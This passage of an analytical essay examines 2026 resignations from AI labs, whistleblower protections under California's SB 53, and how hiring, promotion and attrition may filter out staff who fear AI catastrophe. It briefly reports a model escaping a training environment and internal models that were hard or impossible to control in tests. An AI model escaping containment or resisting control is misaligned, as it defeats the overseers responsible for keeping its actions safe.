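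An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed changes to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. The claim about holding back models was true, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, but it didn't address Robinson's complaint that OpenAI tends to find problems by running into them.

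Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 凤凰网 quoted commenters who wanted anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that he alone decided to speak out. Wealth may well have made it easier for him to leave, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI plans carefully enough.

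### What changed within three months

Public attention, company statements and actual decisions are easy to confuse, because a statement that gets wide coverage can look like a result.

| Event | Public attention | What companies and governments said | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignations, February 2026 | About 1 million views of Sharma's letter in two days | No commitment that anyone has traced to the resignations | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause that same month, for other reasons |
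| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Wide news coverage | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Training pauses had already begun; the US and China opened a dialogue on AI in September |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | More than 115 million views of his post | AI executives signed a non-binding White House pledge | OpenAI paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1, both with other causes |
| Robinson's resignation, October 2026 (two months so far) | An essay in The Atlantic and wide coverage | OpenAI listed its safety measures | Nothing traceable to him by early December |

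*Pacing the Frontier* can't have caused the first of the summer's pauses, which began before the statement appeared. Nolan said the later steps to pause training were partly a response to growing concern, including the employees' letter, so the letter may have made some pauses longer or wider.

The statement didn't stop OpenAI from moving on to a stronger model. On 28 August, exactly a month after it appeared, the company began training one that it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than Astra.

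The signers' request to the US government got a partial response. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in late September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and in October that six AI companies had signed a White House accord. The dialogue could lead to the international effort the signers wanted, though the accord is further from it. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, described the pledge that executives signed with President Trump around the start of October as a hastily written, non-binding promise of more safety controls. There is no public evidence that the employees' statement caused the dialogue or the accord, although it showed officials that many of the industry's leaders would accept pacing.

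Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that by early October Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan. This went further than the July statement, which asked only for the means to slow down. Coxon's post and the public reaction may have made it easier for both men to say so, but they also had other reasons, including a string of incidents and not wanting to slow down alone.

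Coxon's influence on particular decisions is harder to find. OpenAI paused some training 17 days after he resigned and confirmed three days later that it had shelved GPT-6.1. But a model had escaped from a training environment on 20 September, and testers had found faults in GPT-6.1. At most, public alarm made executives quicker to accept the test results. Even that would be useful, because it would mean that resigning can help the testers still at the company.

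SiliconANGLE quoted the AI investor Azeem Azhar, who wrote that if Anthropic was honest about the danger, "this risk better appear on their S-1", the document a company files before selling shares. The filings Anthropic made that autumn for its share sale did warn investors about the acceleration of its AI research. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, so the filings would probably have included a warning even if Coxon had stayed.

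Three months may also be too short to judge the 2026 resignations. *Right to Warn* achieved almost nothing in its first three months, but some of its ideas later became law. The resignations could also have a delayed effect, especially if Robinson is right that the pressure has to come from outside.

Across these cases, size and publicity predict success poorly. Coxon's post had perhaps 19 times as many views as Leike's and changed no identifiable decision, while Vox's report on the exit agreements led to a reversal within about a week. The successful protests at Google and OpenAI made a specific demand that the company could meet at once, such as "Don't renew this contract", "bring back Altman" or "release us from this clause". "Stop gambling with our lives" may be justified, but it doesn't specify an action the company could take immediately.

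### What the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which also makes large developers follow their published safety frameworks, gives some staff specific protection. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53 itself.

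The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

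Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month, and must tell its officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. This could help a tester whose manager won't pass on a warning, because the directors will still hear about it.

The protection has three limits. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson's job might well have qualified, but Coxon's work on pretraining probably wouldn't have. Second, it covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not giving documents to a journalist or an outside safety group. Third, the danger must be specific and substantial, and a general belief that the company is racing too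 fast is unlikely to count.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, and federal law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors. The federal protection matters more as labs sell shares to the public, because a false statement about safety could then become securities fraud. But both laws cover only reports of suspected lawbreaking, and training a very dangerous model is mostly legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill proposed to protect people across the United States who report serious AI dangers, even if the company had broken no law.

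The limit on who may receive a report became important in October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company did not say what the information was.

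ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three fired researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought the company had disclosed too little. He argued that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that outsiders can't judge a punishment as serious as firing without knowing what kind of information was involved.

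If the allegation is true, SB 53 would probably not have protected the disclosure, whatever the documents contained, because an outside safety group isn't on the law's list of people who may receive a protected report. Companies do need to protect their secrets, since details of how a model breaks into computer systems could do great harm if they leaked, and a lab can't run sensitive tests if it doesn't trust its testers. But the dismissals probably also made other staff more cautious about talking to outside experts, even about harmless information. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding approved outside evaluators to that list.

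### One chance, and the need for clear evidence

Joe Rogero, a critic of safety jobs at frontier labs, raises a problem that even good legal protection wouldn't remove. Some people take these jobs partly to be able to warn the world if they see something terrible. Rogero objects that a whistleblower gets only one chance and needs clear evidence to use it. After going public, the person loses access to the company's systems and meetings, and often the job. If the evidence is ambiguous, the company can dispute it, the public will lose interest, and the whistleblower will have nothing more to reveal.

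Suppose a researcher has worrying but ambiguous test results, and thinks that publishing them now has a 10% chance of changing the company's decision. Waiting a year would give a 30% chance of finding clear evidence, which would have a 50% chance of changing the decision. Waiting therefore has a 15% chance of success, so the researcher should wait. But if there is also a 40% chance that the delay makes the warning too late, that figure falls to 9%, and it is better to publish now. Waiting is much riskier when models improve as fast as they did in 2026.

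Clear evidence of the dangers that worry pessimists most may also be rare. A leaked email can prove that a company lied about a test, but no single document is likely to prove that a future model will escape human control. Leading experts disagree about whether one will, and the company can truthfully reply that its own experts have seen the same results and reached a different conclusion.

Rogero's objection applies most strongly to people who take a job mainly to blow the whistle. It applies less to safety researchers who see whistleblowing as one option among several, since they can do useful work for years without ever needing to blow the whistle. Staff can also report anonymously to the directors, which lets them stay in their jobs and raise concerns again. Separate reports of the same problem from several employees are harder to ignore than one. Labs can make such reports more useful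 by keeping dated records of test results, warnings and the decisions that followed, which investigators could check later.

The evidence from 2024 and 2026 fits Rogero's view quite well. Coxon had no secret document or specific safety breach at Anthropic to report. His warning reached a huge audience, but executives could agree with much of it and carry on as before. The exit agreements affected far fewer people, but reporters had the text of the clause, and OpenAI could not defend it.

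## How selection can thin out pessimists without a rule against them

When a worried researcher resigns, the remaining staff are slightly less worried on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. The same effect can occur at several other points in a career. Most of the pessimists who might have joined a lab could decide not to apply, and its managers might never notice because they don't meet those people.

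The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the standard account of this process in a 1987 address, which Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. He argued that an organisation's behaviour depends mainly on the kinds of people in it. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), employers choose people who resemble their existing staff (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition). Schneider expected organisations to become more uniform over time, and therefore ingrown and slow to change.

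Promotion and changes of mind also matter at a frontier lab, which makes five steps:

1. **Applying.** A researcher who thinks a lab makes the world more dangerous is less likely to want a job there.
2. **Hiring.** An interviewer who looks for enthusiasm about the company's plans may prefer optimists without ever asking about risk.
3. **Promotion.** Managers promote people whose judgement they trust, and they may trust judgement that resembles their own.
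4. **Leaving.** Someone who expects disaster may find the work more stressful, or quit after losing an argument about safety.
5. **Changing their minds.** Those who stay may gradually adopt the views of their colleagues and bosses.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 researchers are qualified to work at a lab. They fall into five groups of 20, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The share who join the lab falls as worry rises, from 90% of the most optimistic group to 80%, 60%, 40% and finally 10% of the most worried. Of those who join, 80% from the two most optimistic groups are still there a few years later, along with 70% from the middle group and 50% from the two most worried groups.

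| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Qualified | Join | Stay (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 25% | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **56** | **40.6** |
| **Mean estimate** | **18.2%** | **9.25%** | **7.7%** |

In this example, the mean estimate falls by more than half, even though no interviewer asked about risk and nobody changed their mind. Differences in who joins account for about 85% of the fall. Resignations contribute much less to it, though they attract far more attention.

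The joining rates combine the share of people who apply with the share of applicants the lab hires. Only 10% of the most worried group join. That could be because 12.5% apply and the lab hires 80% of them, or because 80% apply and the lab hires 12.5% of them. The lab's interviewers may be blameless in the first case and are probably filtering heavily in the second, but a survey of current staff would look the same in both.

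Promotion can widen the gap. If the lab promotes 20% of the remaining staff in the two most optimistic groups, 15% in the middle group and 10% in the two most worried groups, the people it promotes have a mean estimate of 6%, compared with 7.7% for all remaining staff. Changes of mind can weaken the strongest dissent without changing the average. If all the remaining staff move a quarter of the way towards their colleagues' average, the person who began at 50% now says 39%.

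The direction of the selection effect depends on the employer. A lab known for taking catastrophe seriously might attract worried people and put off those who find the worry silly. If the joining rates are reversed, the mean among the 56 who join is about 26%. Even if worried people then leave at the same higher rates as before, the mean among those who stay is 23%, still above the original pool's 18.2%. A series of resignations by pessimists therefore doesn't show that a lab is more optimistic than the field.

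Selection makes the staff's opinion weaker evidence about the risk. If a lab mostly attracts and keeps people who think the risk is low, its staff will say the risk is low whether or not it is. This doesn't show that their average estimate is wrong. If the true risk were 5%, the filtered staff would be closer to it than the original 100 people. That original pool was also selected, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom train as alignment researchers.

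### How well the model has held up

Tests of Schneider's model have had mixed results, and most measured personality instead of beliefs. The broadest support came from *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), which compared about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations and found that their personalities differed between organisations. Because the study compared managers at a single point in time, it can't show whether applying, hiring or leaving produced the difference. Part of the difference may also come from people's professions. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) studied 6,582 people and found that they resembled each other within occupations as well as within organisations. A lab's staff should therefore be compared with other AI researchers, not the general public.

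The evidence that people apply to organisations like themselves is weak. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, showed 211 students videos about two employers, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded the success of the whole company. Students who chose the first employer were very similar to those who chose the second on 14 measures of what motivated them. They differed slightly only in their need for achievement, and that difference could have been chance. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, compared the values of 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff and managers. Once he allowed for the type of work people wanted, applicants showed no sign of preferring companies that shared their values.

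These results may not carry over to frontier labs. Few job applicants see an electricity company as a threat to humanity, so they have little reason to choose between such companies on principle. A researcher who thinks one lab is reckless has a much stronger reason to avoid it.

The evidence on hiring is somewhat stronger. In-Sue Oh and colleagues followed staff at three South Korean companies for *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018). Hiring did more than applying or leaving to make each company's staff alike, while differences in who applied did most to make the companies differ from each other. But Billsberry's *Selecting for Fit* (2004) found only small effects among 412 applicants to the utilities, and only when applicants met the people choosing them. Applicants did better if their values resembled those of the people in the department, but resembling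 the top team's values made no difference. If labs work the same way, an interviewer's own views may matter more than the company's official ones.

Oh told Fox School of Business (2018) that people whose personalities resemble their managers' are more likely to be promoted. But an older study of 344 managers in four British organisations, which Billsberry reviews, found that senior managers were no more typical of their organisation than anyone else.

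The best long-run study of leaving found no sign that it filters employees by personality. Bretz and Dreher (1990) used an oil company's records on 529 employees hired between 1964 and 1966 and given personality tests soon afterwards. The 174 who were still there 15 years later had much the same personalities as those who had left, and were no more like one another. The sample was large enough to detect even a very small effect. Bretz and Dreher suggested that researchers should look at attitudes, values and interests instead.

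Political opinions are closer to beliefs about AI risk, and they seem to affect who leaves. Company directors who disagree politically with a new chief executive are more likely to leave, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Directors who disagree politically with an incoming CEO*. Disagreement had a stronger effect on leaving than agreement had on staying. In private equity, however, McCombs School of Business' *Political Misfits in the Workplace* reports that conservatives in mostly liberal offices left sooner than other staff, while liberals in mostly conservative offices stayed longer. Some pessimists may also stay at a lab because they think nobody else will object.

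People's stated opinions also change after they join. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization?*, tracked executives' political donations at 823 American firms between 2000 and 2022. Executives moved towards the politics of a strongly partisan chief executive, but the shift became detectable only after several years of working together. Hudson found no sign that such chief executives appointed people who already agreed with them.

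Hudson's executives may have changed what they expressed without changing what they believed. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, built a theoretical model in which people enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, so an organisation's norms drift away from what its members think. In the model, such norms are more likely in organisations that people are keen to belong to, which describes frontier labs. A lab could therefore sound optimistic while many of its staff are privately frightened.

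These studies make some drift towards uniformity plausible, but their findings differ on which step causes it. Jackson and Chung point out that organisations also face pressures towards variety. A fast-growing lab that hires thousands of people from other companies may become more varied even if each manager prefers people who share their views.

### How decent employees can make up a reckless company

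A shortage of pessimists matters most if it changes what the company does. The researcher Vojta Kovarik argued in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that a company can take risks its staff would reject if they understood them. Kovarik's toy example gives an AI company two options:

- **Option A:** a 10% chance of destroying the world, and a 90% chance that nothing happens.
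- **Option B:** a certain loss of 20% of the company's market share.

In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, because it can't lose more than everything it has. If its value is proportional to its market share, Option A leaves it with 90% of that value on average and Option B with 80%, so it should choose A, as it would at any risk of destruction below 20%. For a human being, A is monstrous because, with eight billion people alive, it means 800 million deaths in expectation to save one company a fifth of its market.

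One way to get decent people to go along with A is to hire those who sincerely underestimate the danger. Suppose researchers will accept a gamble like A only if they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or less, so none of those who accept it thinks they are being reckless. In the worked example, these researchers make up 40% of the original pool, but 61% of those who join and 67% of those who stay.

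Kovarik also describes mechanisms that don't depend on biased beliefs. A company could hire people who are too shy to object. It could replace anyone who refuses to take part, so that refusing seems pointless unless many colleagues refuse too. It could also split information between teams. If recognising the danger requires three facts and a different team knows each one, nobody may put them together. Ordinary business habits can produce the same result without anyone planning it, and successful companies may have acquired such habits simply because they help profits.

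Kovarik gives a good reason to resist even when a replacement is available. Replacing someone causes delay, and the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired that person first.

Kovarik presented the list as proof that such a company could exist, but was unsure how much each mechanism matters at real companies or whether the overall effect is harmful. A commenter added that the familiar argument about less careful rivals could lead employees to accept a dangerous option even without any filter. Kovarik's argument still shows that meeting thoughtful, well-meaning people at a lab is weak evidence that the lab will act responsibly.

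### When the most optimistic lab decides

Selection can also work between companies, without anyone being hired or leaving. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people or groups can each take, alone, an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best, but they judge the action independently and make mistakes. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile.

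If the action is in fact harmful, and each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A lab may go ahead with a new kind of training that isn't worth doing even if no lab is greedy or biased. Suppose the training has a true value of −1, on a scale where anything above zero is worth doing, and each lab's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab then has a 16% chance of thinking the training worthwhile. The chance that at least one lab goes ahead is about 50% with four labs and 58% with five.

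An optimistic lab can correct for this by asking why the others have held back. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1, not just above zero. They also suggest a majority vote, but point out that it can exclude people who are unable to take the action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among frontier labs would leave out those who thought starting one was a mistake.

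The unilateralist's curse is weaker when groups make the same errors, as labs probably do, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. It also applies to leaks. If hundreds of employees can each publish a secret, the one most convinced that publication would help makes the decision for all of them. Bostrom and his coauthors accept that a rule of deferring to colleagues is awkward here, because it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. One of their answers is to imagine a vote that includes outsiders.

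### When the doubters leave first

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) suggests that when something shakes a group's faith, its doubters leave first, and the remaining members are more fervent on average. The title refers to a way physicists can cool a cloud of atoms, by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms can escape. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average amount of energy with it, so the remaining cloud gets colder.

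At a lab, the doubters would be people who have lost confidence in the company. In the worked example, those who leave have a mean risk estimate of 13.4%, compared with 9.25% among everyone who joined. Evaporative cooling is a version of Schneider's attrition, but Yudkowsky added that departures can lead to more departures, because once the most extreme dissenters have gone, the next most worried person becomes the oddball. A random group of eight people from the original pool has a 98% chance of including someone who puts the risk at 25% or more. That chance falls to 79% among those who join the lab and 65% among those who stay. Pessimists are therefore less likely to find allies at each stage, which could make them more likely to leave too.

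Yudkowsky drew partly on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a small group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. According to the book, the group became more committed when neither the saucers nor the flood came. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) concluded from newly opened archives that this was false, and that the leader recanted and the group broke up. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, thought that Kelly might be exaggerating the difference between the book and the archives.

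The average level of worry must still fall if the most worried people leave, but losing this example weakens the claim that the remaining members grow more fervent. Yudkowsky's other cases, such as the split among followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, are anecdotes. A shock may also cause a whole group to disband, or persuade the people who stay that the doubters were right.

Yudkowsky advised groups to keep tolerating dissenters long after expelling them seems justified. He also presented an opposing argument from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought a science makes real progress only once its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders and take a large body of shared technical knowledge for granted. A lab's safety team may likewise work faster if it doesn't have to justify its starting assumptions to every newcomer.

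### When people talk themselves round

Motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept welcome conclusions on weaker evidence than unwelcome ones, changes a group's beliefs without changing who is in it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people look for reasons that would convince a neutral observer, and believe what they want only if they can find them. Much of the evidence about the risk from future AI is ambiguous, which leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning.

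Suppose a researcher joins a lab believing that the chance of catastrophe is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Over two years, ten results come in: five alarming ones that should each multiply the odds by 1.5, and five reassuring ones that should each divide them by 1.5. A researcher who weighs all ten correctly returns to 25%. If the researcher instead gives the reassuring results full weight but each alarming one only half its proper weight (multiplying the odds by the square root of 1.5), the estimate falls to 11%, even though every step feels to the researcher like a response to evidence.

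A lab employee has several motives to read the evidence optimistically, including shares in the company, friendships at work and the wish to believe their years there were well spent. An outside critic whose funding and reputation depend on AI being dangerous may likewise give reassuring results too little weight. A growing gap between the views of lab staff and outsiders therefore wouldn't show which group was biased.

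These effects need different remedies. Deferring to a wider group would help counter the unilateralist's curse, but could make motivated reasoning worse if the group shared the same motives. Keeping dissenters would help counter evaporative cooling, but wouldn't stop them from gradually talking themselves out of their views.

### A filter that can always be moved

The main objection to the theory is that almost no evidence could disprove it. If interviewers never ask about risk, a critic can say that the filter is hidden in "culture fit". If culture-fit scores are unrelated to pessimism, the critic can say that recruiters don't contact pessimists. If recruiters contact everyone, the critic can say that the lab's reputation put pessimists off. A commenter on Kovarik's post warned against repeatedly claiming that "the real mechanism is even more indirect", and compared the problem with research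 on discrimination. Employers can discriminate without a written rule, so investigators have to look for indirect causes. But someone who keeps looking will eventually find something suspicious even at an innocent employer.

Bretz and Dreher made a similar complaint about Schneider's model, because a workforce might become more alike on thousands of traits, and there is little theory to predict which ones should matter. The claim about pessimists has the same weakness on a smaller scale. "Pessimist" covers at least four different beliefs, and each could be filtered at any of five steps, so there are at least 20 possible filters to test for. If 20 tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, a lab with no filter has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

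Critics can avoid this by stating in advance which belief they mean, at which step the lab loses people who hold it, and whom they are comparing the staff with. For the belief that catastrophe is likely, the tests could look like this:

| Step | What to compare | What would count against a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Qualified researchers who apply and those who don't | Both groups are about equally worried |
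| Hiring | Offers to equally skilled applicants | Pessimists get offers as often as optimists |
| Promotion | Promotions among people with similar performance | Worry at the time of joining doesn't predict who rises |
| Leaving | Staff who leave and staff who stay | Leavers were no more worried when they joined |
| Changing their minds | The same people's estimates each year, and those of similar outsiders | Staff and outsiders change by similar amounts |

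An outside body would have to collect the answers and keep them from managers, or worried staff might not answer honestly. If the worked example were true, a survey of the 56 joiners would easily detect the fall from 18.2% to 9.25%, but a study would need to follow roughly 150 people to have a good chance of finding the smaller difference between leavers and stayers. A small study that found no difference between them would be only weak evidence against the claim about resignations, but if a large study found none, critics should drop that claim instead of moving it to another step.

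## What is known about who joins, who rises and who leaves

Most public evidence about who joins and leaves frontier labs comes from job applicants, former employees and the few current employees who speak openly. Anthropic's hiring process has received the most attention because some of its questions are unusual.

### What Anthropic asks applicants

Every applicant to Anthropic has a culture interview, which covers values and motives instead of technical skill. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* described one of the questions. An anonymous applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a broader question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Both accounts could be accurate, because a former employee said that Anthropic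 suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the interview didn't include this question in the past. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, mention applicants getting it in 2025.

The interview question about shares is a poor way to keep out people who fear AI. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should find it easy to say they would give up some shares to prevent that. Applicants who care about money and admit it are the most likely to do badly. One person wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy with worthless shares and wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they added.

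But the question only tests whether an applicant would accept the company's own decision to stop. It doesn't cover an employee who thinks the company should stop even though its leaders disagree. An applicant who already thinks it should stop could give a perfect answer about the shares and then have trouble explaining why they want the job.

Applicants can also rehearse their answers, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews with engineers from AI companies. Suppose half of all applicants would sincerely put safety before their shares, and all of them say so. If 30% of the others give the same answer, 77% of those who pass are sincere. Once the question is well known and 80% of the others have learned the expected answer, the figure falls to 56%. One of Axios's sources said Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons.

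Anthropic was interested in applicants' motives from early on. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that in 2022, when the company had about forty employees, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He said yes, without being sure whether the job depended on it. When someone at lunch said that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk, a colleague replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and an awkward pause followed. These are one junior employee's memories from four years earlier, but they suggest a culture that favored pessimists over enthusiasts rather than filtering pessimists out.

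### Who refuses to join OpenAI

Leo Gao described a different pattern at OpenAI in the comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Gao called selective hiring "very real", but in Gao's account much of the selection is people's own choice. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Gao guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't see extinction from AI as a serious possibility, and that a majority probably don't take general AI very seriously either.

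Another commenter thought it "insane" that most staff would disbelieve something the heads of the labs repeatedly say in public, and asked whether a taboo stopped people from discussing it. Gao thought a taboo wasn't needed to explain the disbelief, because for most people a job is just a job. The average employee of Waymo, the self-driving car company, probably has no strong beliefs about the future of self-driving cars. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year Gao had worked there, and groups of recent recruits from Google or Amazon brought their old companies' cultures with them.

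Growth like that would reduce the proportion of pessimists even if none of them left. Suppose a lab has 100 employees whose mean estimate of the risk is 20%, and it hires another 100 whose mean is 5%. The overall mean falls to 12.5%. If ten of the original employees with a mean of 40% then leave, and the lab replaces them with ten recruits whose mean is 5%, the overall mean falls to 10.75%. Growth accounts for about four-fifths of the total fall.

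A commenter wasn't satisfied with this explanation, because people at OpenAI had not always lacked strong views on the subject. The commenter thought that if a company's behaviour puts worried people off applying and makes those already there feel sidelined, the obvious interpretation is that the company has filtered against them. That is a fair description of the effect, but fixing biased interviews wouldn't help, because interviewers can't hire people who never apply. OpenAI would have to change what worried researchers dislike about it.

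Gao also wrote that OpenAI doesn't really fire people for caring about extinction. The one arguable exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 in complicated circumstances. Most worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, after those comments. The company called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News. Firing people for their conduct can still discourage others who share their beliefs.

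### Worried people in senior jobs

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, so labs do not keep out everyone with a high estimate of the risk.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in September 2026, after Coxon resigned, that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was writing in a personal capacity, Nolan reported. One would expect the opposite if labs mainly promoted optimists.

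Marks gave an impression rather than figures, and senior staff could be more worried even if worry doesn't help anyone get promoted. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Early employees have had the most time to rise. Suppose that 60% of 500 early hires are worried, compared with 20% of 4,500 later ones, and that half of the early hires hold senior jobs, compared with 5% of the later ones. Suppose also that within each group, worry makes no difference to who rises. Then 41% of senior staff are worried, compared with 22% of everyone else. Marks could therefore be right even if Anthropic slightly preferred to promote optimists. Senior staff may also worry more because they see more of what the unreleased models can do.

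Some evidence suggests that worry is now widespread at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely, so not everyone who wants training to stop has left.

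OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

The report is good evidence that serious pessimists work at both labs, but weak evidence of how common they are. "Many" could mean dozens of employees or thousands. Two dozen people are less than half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of the sources worked at neither company. Frightened people also have more reason to talk to a reporter.

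It is also hard to reconcile with Marks's remark, because several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Worry may rise with seniority and then fall at the very top. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), who wants development to stop, cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, he had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A chief executive preparing to sell shares to the public has reasons to sound calm on television, so his private estimate is hard to infer from either remark.

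### Fear of AI and doubts about the company

Hubinger and Marks are frightened of the technology but still think their work at Anthropic is worthwhile. Carlsmith also thought working there was worthwhile, and joined despite putting the chance of catastrophe in double digits. These cases are hard to explain if labs select against people who think the risk is high, but they are consistent with selection based on what people conclude from that risk, such as whether working at a lab is worthwhile.

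People who think a company does harm are less likely to work there. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Researchers who believe that have little reason to apply there, even if an interviewer would rate them highly.

Some people who leave describe the same change of mind. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he says he left partly because he "no longer felt confident" that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and he doesn't mention becoming more afraid of AI.

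New York Magazine found a similar pattern when it interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, concludes that they had known about the danger all along, and had even joined because of it. It concludes that they then lost trust in the companies and the people who run them, which is different from coming to think the risk is higher. Their reasons for leaving varied, as some objected to military work and some thought that research on unemployment would go better elsewhere. The magazine chose whom to interview, and eight people can't show why most people leave.

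A survey that measured only fear would miss a filter against people who think the labs should stop. Suppose that 30% of researchers, both inside and outside the labs, put the risk above 10%. Of this group, half of those outside think the labs should stop, but only a tenth of those inside do. Support for stopping would then start at 15% among outsiders and 3% among staff, even though the survey would show both to be equally afraid.

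Every organisation lacks people who think it shouldn't exist, but this matters more at AI labs because they claim that they would stop or slow down when necessary. Few pacifists join an army, and nobody concludes that its recruiters are biased, but an army isn't expected to decide whether to abolish itself. Anthropic says it may hold back, and somebody inside has to argue for doing so when the time comes. If very few employees are inclined to think the company should hold back, it will probably reach that conclusion later than it should.

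Company culture also does not filter out every pessimist. Coxon worked at two labs for three years before he left, and the insiders who want training to stop apparently still have their jobs.

### How many safety staff leave

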